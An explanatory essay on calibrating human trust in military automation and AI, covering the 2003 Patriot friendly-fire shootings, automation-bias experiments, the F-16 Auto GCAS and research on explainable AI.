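- In a virtual environment, 26 soldiers used a lethal drone and an armed robot while the researchers measured performance and reliance.
- Eighteen soldiers took part in three weeks of mock battles. Eleven of them, from one platoon, trained with a lethal drone and used it, and they answered questionnaires before training, after training and after each level of mission.
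- Twenty-three soldiers used a four-legged robot and AI mission-planning software in an exercise that connected many new systems to one network.
- At live-fire events, 18 soldiers dropped training rounds from a drone and six others trained with the armed robot.

This setting is better than most in trust research. The participants were soldiers, the machines were real or closely modelled on real ones, and the researchers lived alongside one unit for a month with cameras and microphones. They also saw equipment fail in ways that would be hard to stage in a laboratory. The drone event ended when all three drones had broken. The robot malfunctioned, and only four of its six users managed to adjust its sights and finish a practice round.

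The laboratory also wrote its own questionnaire, because its researchers thought that general ones such as Jian's don't cover what is specific to trusting a weapon in battle. With advice from soldiers at West Point, they asked respondents to compare an AI with a "battle buddy" at tasks such as providing covering fire, guarding a flank and avoiding friendly fire. They then ran a factor analysis on the data from the mock battles, the networking exercise and the virtual environment. This statistical method looks for groups of questions that people tend to answer alike.

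The analysis found four factors. One concerned whether the machine works and follows the mission plan, another its danger or negligence, and another how it compares with a soldier. The last was hard to interpret because it contained favourable questions about trust that loaded negatively. Mezzacappa and colleagues conclude that this version may not measure trust clearly, and they suspect that some questions were confusing and some asked two things at once. The sample may also have contributed, since those three events involved only 67 soldiers using different machines in different conditions.

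The laboratory has a large archive but has not yet published results on calibration. The 2025 paper gives no trust scores and reports that analysis is still under way. The most promising data may come from the live-fire drone trial, where the researchers divided the soldiers into three groups and the drones performed better for some groups than for others. If trust was well calibrated, it should have been highest in the group with the best drone and lowest in the group with the worst, and it should have fallen as the drones broke. With 18 soldiers in all, the trial could reliably detect only a large difference.

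It is unclear whether CaTE is still operating in late 2026. It published a guidebook on autonomous weapons in April 2025, and Mezzacappa and colleagues expected future funding to pay for the rest of their analysis. Carnegie Mellon University's *Renewed Mission* announces that the Pentagon has renewed the Software Engineering Institute's contract for five years. The renewal secures the institute, which hosts CaTE, but the pilot centre could still close.

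## How operators come to trust too much or too little

Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley set out the usual meanings of "misuse" and "disuse" in *Humans and Automation* (1997), a review that draws heavily on aviation. Misuse, or over-reliance, includes failing to watch for a machine's errors. Disuse often follows too many false alarms. They also describe "abuse", in which designers or managers automate a job without considering what work remains for the operator. Abuse often leads to misuse or disuse, because an operator with one screen, no second source of information and a minute to decide may be unable to use the machine well.

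### How the habits form

Misuse often starts with a good record. Suppose the analyst checks the lorry program's first 300 labels and finds no mistakes. A program that errs 1% of the time would get through 300 labels without a mistake only about one time in twenty, so she can be fairly confident that the true error rate is lower, and it is reasonable for her to check less. But those labels come from the roads and weather she has worked in, and she may still be checking less when the dust arrives.

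Armies can make the same mistake. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working with the US Army's Patriot air-defence system. He writes that the Army came out of the 1991 Gulf War very pleased with Patriot's performance against Iraqi Scud missiles, although scientists disputed how many it had hit and there were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In his account, the Army congratulated itself, became complacent, and so came to place unwarranted trust in the system's automatic mode.

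Distrust after a bad start can be harder to correct than overtrust after a good one. If the program mislabels three of its first ten lorries and the analyst turns it off, she will not learn whether she was unlucky or whether the engineers have since fixed the fault. Disuse can continue for years without anyone noticing, whereas accidents sometimes expose misuse.

People also differ in how much they trust AI before they have used a system. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) cites a survey of 18,000 adults in which 70% of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 25% in the United States. Younger people trusted it more than older people. If this is due to age rather than generation, commanders may always be warier than their operators.

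Workload affects how much an operator checks. Automation can leave operators with less to do from moment to moment but more to watch, and Hawley says that people are very bad at watching for rare failures. A US general asked the Army's researchers how to keep a Patriot crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The crew's attention drifts while nothing happens, and when something does, they have to work out what is going on before they can judge whether the machine is right. Too much information has a similar effect. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior US Air Force acquisition officer, as saying that the mental load is already "literally overwhelming" operators.

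Some AI systems produce outputs faster than anyone can check them. ExecutiveGov's *How the Air Force Is Deploying AI From the Battlefield to the Back Office* reports that in Air Force experiments in 2025, two AI systems produced over 6,000 solutions to 20 battlefield problems within an hour. At ten seconds each, a person would need almost 17 hours to look at them all. A commander would look at the first few on the list and rely on the software, or on a colleague, to have put the right ones there.

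Training can help operators decide what to check or teach them not to check at all. Hawley writes that Patriot training before 2003 emphasised rote drills and certifying soldiers to join a crew. A soldier could pass by following procedures correctly, without ever encountering a case in which the system was wrong.

The unit's rewards and punishments matter too. An analyst who must write a report when she overrides the program, but not when she accepts its label, has a reason to accept doubtful labels. Holding people accountable for results may not offset this. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that telling them they would have to account for their performance made little difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. This suggests a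 culture of checking works better than the threat of an inquiry, although the pilots who felt accountable may have differed in other ways.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. One of the manufacturer's engineers told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded air, where misidentification is more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using automatic mode. After the Gulf War, the Army used that mode anyway. Hawley, who summarised the research on such systems in a 1992 paper, could not persuade the Army to be cautious.

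The first shooting took place early in the invasion of Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, gives the time as 23:48 on 22 March 2003, which was 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait, so accounts give two dates. A Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq had just begun its descent towards its base. Its flight path matched the pattern that Patriot's computer used to recognise anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

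The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when they saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. It was actually a Tornado aircraft. Their equipment sent it a signal asking it to identify itself but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The missile killed both of the Tornado's crew.

The British board of inquiry found eight contributory factors. Five concerned Patriot and its use:

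- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered many such weapons worldwide. The board thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.
- The rules of engagement were not strong enough to stop a crew from firing on a misclassified friendly aircraft in self-defence.
- Crews learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". They practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms.
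- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery and did not have the full picture of the airspace.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for one of the identification signals that all coalition aircraft used.

The Tornado's identification equipment was also faulty, probably because of a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The remaining factors were route and airspace planning that ignored the positions of the Patriot batteries, and misleading instructions for flying without working identification.

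US Central Command gave a narrower explanation. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command officials blamed the misidentification on the failure of the aircraft's equipment, and that investigators found the crew had followed existing procedures. Both inquiries agree that the crew followed procedures, and this is the most worrying finding because it means that trained soldiers killed two allies while following their rules. The Register (2004) described the troops as inexperienced, but the British summary calls them fully trained.

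Given what the crew knew, their decision is hard to condemn. They expected to die if the missile was real and they held fire, which is a reason to shoot even on fairly weak evidence. But the evidence was weaker than they thought. The symbol and the missing reply looked like two separate signs of an enemy, although the computer had already used the missing reply to choose the symbol. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Nobody had taught them that waiting a few seconds could change the classification.

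The next day, a Patriot battery targeted a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot fired a missile that disabled the battery's radar. By then commanders wanted a further check before their batteries fired. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so they could not fire until someone returned them to ready.

This precaution contributed to the third incident, on 2 April. Electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. He either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what that meant, and the first available launcher fired. Hawley explains that the interceptor searched for its target with its own seeker, found no missile, and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 that happened to be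 there. It killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley doesn't believe the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged the aircraft.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the missile after launch. Hawley thinks the board judged him in hindsight, since the crews in both shootings did what the Army had trained them to do. He calls their over-reliance automation misuse and says investigators identified it as a major cause. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, much of the fault was abuse, because the Army put a barely supervised machine into crowded airspace and told its crews to trust it.

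Clark and McLemore write that the Army was operating its batteries in a mode that fires without human action, but according to the British summary, the crew launched the missile at the Tornado themselves. The British board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, so its account of that shooting deserves more weight. The difference may not have mattered much to the outcome, because a crew that has learned to accept every classification adds little by pressing the button. Hawley similarly describes an automated system with a poorly trained crew as in effect fully automated.

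Clark and McLemore say that after White's death, Patriot batteries switched to manual modes and the friendly-fire incidents stopped. In Hawley's account the change was more drastic, and the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the shot. A ballistic missile often arrives before they can do so, so in his view the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. He adds that by luck there were no more ballistic missiles to intercept. The lack of further accidents is therefore weak evidence that the new rule was better. Within two weeks, US forces had gone from misuse to something close to disuse. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

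The Army also changed its training so that crews practised incidents like those of 2003 and learned to question the system's classifications. But by 2017 courses were not much longer, soldiers still left the job before they became truly proficient, and similar errors still happened in tests when events did not follow the script.

### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Accidents show how over-trust can kill, but not how common it is. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. Some then received a suggestion labelled as coming from either a human analyst or an AI. Horowitz and Kahn varied how competent the adviser was supposed to be and recorded whether participants changed their answers.

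People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task, people's confidence in their own judgement and how competent the adviser was said to be also made a difference. If knowledge causes this pattern, a short introductory course could move soldiers from disuse to misuse. However, the researchers did not assign people their level of knowledge, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

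Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave more than 500 people a more emotional task in two studies, the first with students in a laboratory and the second with adults online. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked with symbols for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried and decide whether to fire a missile from a drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and they could change their minds.

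The robot disagreed at random, yet participants reversed their judgement in most of the cases in which it disagreed. They were right about 70% of the time before its advice and substantially less accurate after it. If a person who is right 70% of the time reverses 60% of her answers when such an adviser disagrees, regardless of which are correct, she keeps 40% of her right answers and corrects 60% of her wrong ones. Her accuracy in those cases falls to 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 46%, which is below the 50% she would get by choosing at random.

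In the first study, showing the robot on a screen rather than in person made no difference. In the second, people trusted the most humanlike robot modestly more than the least humanlike one. They also deferred more to the robot when they thought it was intelligent.

These results may not apply directly to a trained crew. Holbrook's participants had only a faint memory to rely on, so they could reasonably think that a robot might have seen better. An experienced analyst can return to the image, compare it with other reports and call a colleague. Civilians in an experiment also have no rules of engagement and no commander, and nobody dies if they get it wrong.

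Training does not always prevent people from relying too much on automation. The airline pilots in Mosier and Skitka's simulator made errors by relying on it despite their experience, and the Patriot crews' training had taught them to trust the system. The tendency to defer to automation under uncertainty probably carries over to soldiers, but the size of the effect probably differs because it depends on what the crew can check and what they have practised.

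Recent studies with military participants, such as the US Army's at Picatinny and at its aeromedical laboratory, are more realistic, but they don't settle the question. The Picatinny researchers have not yet published trust scores. The Air Force's 2025 battle-management experiments produced the 6,000 solutions mentioned earlier, but that count doesn't show how often officers would accept a bad one. A better test would give trained crews a mix of good advice and the kind of unreliable advice that Holbrook used, and count how often they accept each.

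### A system that pilots learned to trust

The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, or Auto GCAS, takes control from the pilot for a few seconds when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force began fielding it in 2014. Pilots had good reason to be suspicious of it, since a system that takes over at low altitude could kill them.

The software continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain and calculates whether an escape manoeuvre would still clear the ground. When the pilot has almost no time left to avoid the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. The pilot can override it. The designers' first goal was to do no harm, their second was to stay out of the pilot's way, and their third was to prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because pilots might turn off a system that interfered with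 normal flying, and it could not prevent any collisions while it was off.

The system therefore prevents false activations mainly by waiting until after an alert pilot would have pulled up, so a pilot who is flying low on purpose should rarely trigger it. Markers on the pilot's display move towards each other as activation approaches. However, a later manoeuvre leaves less room for errors in the map or the aircraft's estimated position.

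In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016), Joseph Lyons and colleagues found that test pilots' trust depended on the lack of nuisance activations, on an escape manoeuvre like the one they would have flown themselves, and on training that demonstrated the system's reliability. For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), Nhut Ho and colleagues interviewed operational F-16 pilots over a year. Most trusted the system but kept what the researchers call a healthy scepticism. Stories of saved lives strengthened their trust, and they tended to blame faults on hardware.

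The pilots could judge the system by an unusually clear record. One video from 2016 shows a student pilot losing consciousness in a hard turn and the system pulling his jet out of its dive. It is hard to argue that a pilot in that state would have recovered without help. By the early 2020s the system had saved more than ten pilots. That count doesn't show how accurate the system is, because it leaves out needless activations and crashes that the system failed to prevent.

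The pilots' trust carried risks. Ho and colleagues found that the markers could change how pilots flew, presumably by showing them how much closer to the ground they could go. In *Comparing Trust in Auto-GCAS Between Experienced and Novice Air Force Pilots* (2017), Lyons and colleagues found that novices trusted the system about as much as experienced pilots did but reported a greater potential for complacency. All of these studies relied on pilots' own reports, so they show that trust grew for good reasons but don't prove that it was calibrated.

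Auto GCAS also has a much easier task than Patriot. Terrain is fixed and mapped, whereas Patriot must distinguish moving threats from friendly aircraft. A needless Auto GCAS activation usually causes an unwanted climb, but a needless Patriot launch may kill an ally. Designers of other military AI can copy the priorities and patient approach of Auto GCAS, but they can't count on the danger being mapped in advance.

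### When a better machine gets less checking

Improving a machine can make people worse at catching the errors that remain. Suppose the lorry program mislabels 5% of vehicles and the analyst catches 80% of its mistakes. Of 10,000 labels, 500 are wrong and she misses 100 of them. Engineers then cut the error rate to 1%, which leaves 100 wrong labels. If she relaxes and catches only 20% of them, she misses 80. An 80% cut in the program's errors has reduced the errors that reach the commander by only 20%.

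She isn't necessarily being lazy. At ten seconds per check, she used to find a mistake about every three minutes, and now it takes about 17. Other work may be a better use of that time, provided someone has considered how much harm the remaining errors could do.

In another experiment from 1993, Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people fly a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while automation monitored the engines. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, participants caught about a third of its failures. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they caught about four-fifths. People who had only the engines to monitor did well in either case. Participants became complacent when the automation was consistently reliable and they had other tasks to do, which suggests that varying its reliability or giving operators fewer tasks could help.

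Trainers can expose operators to failures in practice without making the weapon itself unreliable. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this kind of training in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), with 24 participants who ran a simulated process plant with help from a fault-diagnosis program. Those who had seen the program fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. The training reduced complacency but didn't eliminate it, and the study is too small to show much about how often people would still follow a wrong diagnosis.

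Hawley similarly recommends that Patriot crews learn from "tough cases" and find out by experience when the system needs extra scrutiny. But he cautions that simulators cannot easily recreate the extreme situations in which people most need to step in. A crew can become good at spotting the failures its instructors thought of and still miss a new one.

Trainers could also put known errors into ordinary work. Airports do this by adding images of fake weapons to the X-rays that screeners examine. If a unit secretly added enough false labels to raise the lorry program's apparent error rate from 1% to 5%, the analyst would again find a mistake every few minutes. The software would have to reveal each planted error before anyone acted on it, and too many planted errors could teach her to distrust a good program. The method is therefore much better suited to sorting imagery than to a live air-defence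 battle.

Operators can also check too much. Hawley accepts that a crew facing a large salvo of ballistic missiles may have to let Patriot fight automatically, and could be overwhelmed if they supervise it too closely. The training has to teach them to recognise that situation as well as the crowded sky in which they should hold back.

### The Air Force's argument over AI agents

These questions became urgent in 2026 for the US Air Force, which is buying uncrewed jets called collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) to fly with its fighters. The pilot gives a CCA a task, and the aircraft's software works out how to do it. The Air Force is also considering AI agents, which are programs that interpret what a person wants, generate options and coordinate actions.

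Officials on a conference panel in February argued for building trust in small steps. In the transcript, AFA's *AI Autonomy in the Fight* (2026), Cropsey says the service should begin with narrow decisions whose results people can judge for themselves. He compares this to drivers who learned to trust their phone's directions after ignoring them and hitting enough traffic jams. The comparison works better for routine tasks with quick feedback than for combat, where an officer may never learn what would have happened if he had ignored the advice.

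Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the CCA programme, told the same audience that his team shows pilots a behaviour thousands of times in simulation before flying it. Pilots at first wanted a lot of information about what the aircraft was doing, and later asked for much less. Helfrich presented this as earned trust. He may be right, but the novice F-16 pilots' complacency is a reason to test whether these pilots still notice when the aircraft does something wrong. His team has a tool that could help, which records the software's commands and the inputs behind them for pilots to review afterwards.

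Shannon Pallone, who buys command systems for the Space Force, described a case in which operators may have trusted automation too little. Her programme removed automation from a system because the battle managers did not understand its answers, and restored it once they had more experience and could explain its recommendations to their superiors. The removal was disuse only if the answers were good, and it was sensible if nobody could tell whether they were.

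Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, is more worried about disuse. *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Military Times, 2026) reports his view that pilots need to build a basis for trust through simulations and exercises, and his fear that the service will use early setbacks as an excuse to retreat. *'Let the AI do it'* (Stassis, 2026), published the same month, quotes him giving the blunter advice in its title. Kendall said that in simulated battles, pilots with CCAs were beating those without them and losing no crewed fighters. These results are encouraging about the tactics, but a simulated enemy can use only the tricks that somebody programmed. Whether a setback justifies retreat depends on its cause. One bad landing may mean little, but the Tornado shooting revealed faults that were still there ten days later.

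The sharpest disagreement is over how to treat unexpected behaviour. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, an article for War on the Rocks, test pilot Greg Search (2026) describes supervising the first live flight of an aircraft's autonomy software. The aircraft was supposed to stay within an area at a set height and speed, but it made an inappropriate turn, and he intervened to reduce the risk of a collision. He nonetheless argues that the Air Force should stop treating unexpected behaviour as a malfunction, because AI agents may find good solutions that no human would. Without guidance, he says, operators under stress will reject anything they don't understand.

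Search is right that this would waste much of what the service is paying for, but surprise is also one of the few signs of error that an operator can notice quickly. A pilot who learns to expect clever surprises may respond to a faulty aircraft a few seconds too late. Search proposes a manual that rates tasks by how hard they are for the agent, expresses the risk as a probability and accounts for how much attention the operator can spare. This could help if the probabilities come from tests under similar conditions. A pilot could then learn before take-off that odd turns near an irregular boundary are usually mistakes.

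Others in the debate spoke mostly of increasing trust. In September, Barrett (2026) reported in *'It's not science fiction'* that Michael Hiatt, technology chief of the weapons company Epirus, said at a panel on defence against drones that operators need to trust their systems when they have only seconds to respond. He called the case for his kind of weapon "physics fact". Even if physics establishes that a beam will bring down a drone, operators still need to know whether the object on the screen is an enemy drone. The Patriot missiles hit the aircraft they were fired at, but those aircraft had been misidentified. Tucker (2026) wrote in *Will airmen trust AI?* that getting leaders and operators comfortable with agents would take new doctrine, training and permissions. Comfort is a poor goal, because the Patriot crews were also comfortable with their system.

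Air Force Materiel Command, which develops and maintains the service's equipment, plans to teach AI literacy to people in every role, according to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*. If Horowitz and Kahn's curve holds for airmen, a little teaching could lead those who now know nothing about AI to trust it too much, so the courses should include practice with systems that fail.

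The software will also change faster than earlier systems did. Helfrich wants to be able to update a CCA's tactics overnight or between flights, and Kendall recalled that after a flight in an AI-modified F-16, testers could run a million simulations and adjust the software for the next day. F-16 pilots built their trust in Auto GCAS over years in which its job stayed the same, but a CCA pilot's experience may be partly out of date after a day. Before each flight with new software, a unit could rerun the situations in which the old version failed and tell its pilots which results had changed.

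## What explanations do for the operator

Rerunning old failures can show a pilot where new software tends to go wrong, while an explanation should show why the software produced a particular output. If an analyst learns that the software labelled a lorry military because of a gun mount, she can look for the gun mount. If the software was responding to a barracks wall behind the lorry, she can disregard the label. Over time she should learn to accept labels that have good reasons behind them and reject the others.

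To help the analyst judge whether a label is right, an explanation must be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the program reached its output. She must understand it and have time to read it before she acts. The explanation must also look different when the program is wrong, because she can't tell right labels from wrong ones if the reasons for both seem equally good.

Even if explanations for wrong labels tend to look different from explanations for right ones, that may not justify overruling the program. Suppose the program labels 200 vehicles and gets 160 right, and its explanations look suspicious for 60% of the wrong labels and 10% of the right ones. Of the 40 labels with suspicious explanations, 24 are wrong and 16 are right. If the analyst reverses all 40, accuracy rises from 80% to 84%. Now suppose the program improves to 190 right, while the 60% and 10% rates stay the same. Only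 6 of the labels with suspicious explanations are now wrong and 19 are right, so reversing them all would cut accuracy from 95% to 88.5%. With the better program, a suspicious explanation is a reason to check the label again rather than reverse it, and the analyst would still find six of the ten errors by checking only 25 of the 200 labels.

### Ways to explain one label

Suppose the program gives the lorry a military score of 0.92. A saliency map colours the parts of the image that most affected that score. One way to make such a map is to cover each patch of the image in turn and run the program again. If covering the gun mount lowers the score to 0.40 but covering the road lowers it only to 0.91, the map highlights the gun mount. The map is quick to read, but a bright patch on the back of the lorry could mean a gun mount or a tarpaulin. Some maps also fail to show what the program relied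 on. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) scrambled the learned values inside image classifiers and found that some popular methods produced nearly the same maps as before. Those maps looked sensible because they traced the edges of objects, regardless of what the classifier had learned.

Feature weights put numbers on the reasons. LIME, a widely used method, makes many altered copies of the input, records the program's score for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. If the program also uses data on how the vehicle is moving, the formula might be

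score ≈ 0.15 + 0.50 × (gun mount) + 0.25 × (in convoy) + 0.02 × (dust)

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The formula describes the program only for inputs close to this one, and may fit poorly even there. Its weights are also easy to misread. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, warns that explanation tools can highlight variables that have no statistical relationship with the outcome. This can happen even when the explanation is faithful. Dust may be equally common around military and civilian lorries, but the program may use it to correct for blur in the rest of the picture. The weight then describes the program accurately, and an analyst who takes dust as evidence about the lorry makes a mistake.

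Explanation by example shows the analyst the training images that the program treats as most similar to the one she is examining, with their labels. If they all show lorries with gun mounts, she can compare them with her image. If they show mislabelled farm lorries, she has found a fault in the data. In the British-American research that DAIS describes, users preferred examples for images, audio and sensor data, and LIME for text. These preferences are useful to a designer, but people don't always perform best with the explanations they like.

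A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different output. For instance, the program would have classified the lorry as civilian if it had no gun mount. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) describe two difficulties with such explanations in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*. The first is that programs receive pixels rather than the objects people think about, so researchers need a second model to link the program's behaviour to terms people use. The second is that many different changes would usually alter the output, and somebody has to choose which to show. Philosophers illustrate this with flowers that would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them. Only the gardener's failure seems worth mentioning, but nobody has a general method for getting software to make that choice.

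Operators need a fuller display for machines that plan and act. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which sets out three levels of information the display should show: the machine's goals and current actions, its reasoning and the constraints it considered, and its predictions and how uncertain they are. A display might show that a drone is flying to a ridge to watch the lorry, that it rejected the valley route to save its battery, and that it has a 70% chance of arriving in time.

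Joseph Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants directed uncrewed vehicles with help from a software agent that recommended a main plan and a backup. In three of every eight missions, the main plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. As the display added levels, participants chose between the plans more accurately and trusted the agent more, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload. This is better evidence than most because the rise in accuracy shows that participants weren't just agreeing with the agent more often.

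How much a person needs to see also depends on their job. The British-American programme draws on a 2018 paper by Tomsett and colleagues, *Interpretable to Whom?*, which distinguishes between those who create a system, operate it, act on its outputs, are the subject of its decisions, supplied its data, or examine it. For the lorry program, an examiner may want feature weights for thousands of images, while the analyst wants something she can compare with the footage in a few seconds. The commander acts on the output without seeing the screen, so a saliency map is probably no use to him.

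### DARPA's programme and its successor

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, traces the term "explainable AI" to a US Army system for training commanders. That system explained the task rather than how the AI worked, and its evaluators did not specifically measure trust or reliance.

DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, was much larger. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that it aimed to create systems whose decisions end users can understand and "appropriately" trust. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a progress briefing, Gunning (2017) lists six questions a user might put to a system: why it did something, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when the user can trust it, and how to correct an error. The first two call for reasons, but a good test report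 might answer the three about success, failure and trust as well as any explanation could.

The research teams tried three approaches. Some built models whose structure people could follow, some altered neural networks to learn more explainable features, and others treated the model as a black box and inferred an approximate explanation from its behaviour. Turek's slides on the results, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, report user studies with about 12,700 participants, roughly 10,800 of whom took part unsupervised. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough for people to need help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong. Letting users advise the system raised trust significantly more than explanations alone did. The slides cite a May 2019 report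 on the programme's first phase, so these findings may leave out later studies.

In another of its studies, radiologists saw examples that explained how an algorithm diagnosed collapsed lungs. They could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could diagnose the condition. Knowing what a program will answer helps a person catch its mistakes only if she also knows, or can find out, the right answer.

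Some of the programme's gains didn't depend on an operator reading explanations. Researchers at Berkeley used an explanation technique to check whether an image classifier was relying on the same kind of evidence as in training, and to correct it if not. Its accuracy at telling similar aircraft apart rose slightly, from 87.5% to 88.9%.

The programme also produced one of the better experiments on reliance. Druce and colleagues, several of them at the American company Charles River Analytics, had people defend a base in a version of the video game StarCraft 2. Each player had two squads of five marines and could hand control of one squad to an AI. The researchers had sabotaged the AI so that it stopped shooting in certain situations, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the number of marines was odd. The AI did badly against about a third of the waves of attackers.

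Druce and colleagues found that participants better understood when the AI would fail, and scored higher, after studying explanations of its recorded games. They found no significant improvement without explanations. Some players lured enemies out of the bottom left so that the AI would keep shooting. This is how selective reliance should work, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers had planted failures that followed short rules, which an explanation could reveal fairly completely. A vehicle classifier that fails with some combinations of dust, angle and paint may not follow such a simple rule. The players also had a guided tutorial and read explanations aloud, which an analyst with forty labels waiting cannot do.

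Even so, some players rejected correct explanations they understood, because they couldn't imagine a human failing in that way. Others described the AI as scared or overwhelmed. One credited it with tactics when it only attacked the nearest enemy. Clear examples of good and bad behaviour, shown side by side, helped correct these ideas.

The same team found that some programs' decisions have no useful explanation. It trained an agent on Amidar, an arcade game in which the player covers a board while dodging enemies. The agent seemed to dodge cleverly, but the team couldn't produce sensible explanations of its moves. When the researchers removed enemies or marked part of the board as already covered, which should not have made the game harder, the agent's score collapsed. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) cites Adamson's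 criticism that DARPA's programme assumed researchers could show how AI decisions might be explained. That assumption overlooks programs like the Amidar agent, although the failed attempt to explain the agent was still useful because it led the team to the fault.

Charles River is now developing a successor, RELAX, for the US Air Force under a $1.8 million contract. Charles River Analytics' *New AI framework aims to bring explainability to autonomous decision-making* says RELAX will explain planning agents using a dictionary of concepts that operators understand. It mentions several studies with human subjects but gives no results. JED's *FTCN Replay* (2025), an electronic-warfare magazine's summary of an episode of the podcast From the Crows' Nest, credits RELAX with user tests in which explanations improved understanding, use and trust. In the episode, Druce, who leads the research, says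 that those tests belonged to "a former project". His description matches the StarCraft study, so the tests are probably not new evidence.

Druce also says on the podcast that participants' overall trust in the agent rose. Some players had called the AI terrible after a few failures and were reluctant to use it, so participants may have trusted it too little at first.

### When explanations persuade

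Many studies find that explanations raise trust, but few show that the trust was warranted. Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021) report that explanations increased trust in and acceptance of a game-playing system, and their title, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presents higher trust as the goal. In an experiment reported in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), explanations raised trust and reduced mental workload but saved no time. The University of Melbourne's *Explaining AI decisions*, which describes research funded by Australia's defence science agency, reports that explanations raised trust and also improved performance on a resource-allocation task. The improved performance matters more, but the university gives no figures.

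Explanations that contain no information can also raise trust. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020), a review of 21 studies, cites one that found little difference in trust between real explanations and such placebos. Only two of the 21 studies varied how faithful the explanations were. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, Sunny (2025) had people review loan applications with two AIs, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65%. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without explanations and 4.22 with interactive ones, and participants were more willing to accept the less accurate AI when they could follow or challenge its reasoning. This result is worrying but tentative, because the study had only 15 participants across four conditions.

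*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) reports the strongest experiment on this problem. Participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test. The AI was 84% accurate on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions, close to the accuracy of people working alone. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. Each condition of each task had about 100 participants.

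Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the AI's confidence alone. On the beer reviews, people were 89% accurate with the AI's confidence score and 88% accurate when they also saw the explanation for its answer. The average hides that explanations for the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, on both the beer reviews and the logic questions. In effect, the explanations were arguments for whatever the AI had answered. Explanations written by an expert did not significantly improve accuracy either.

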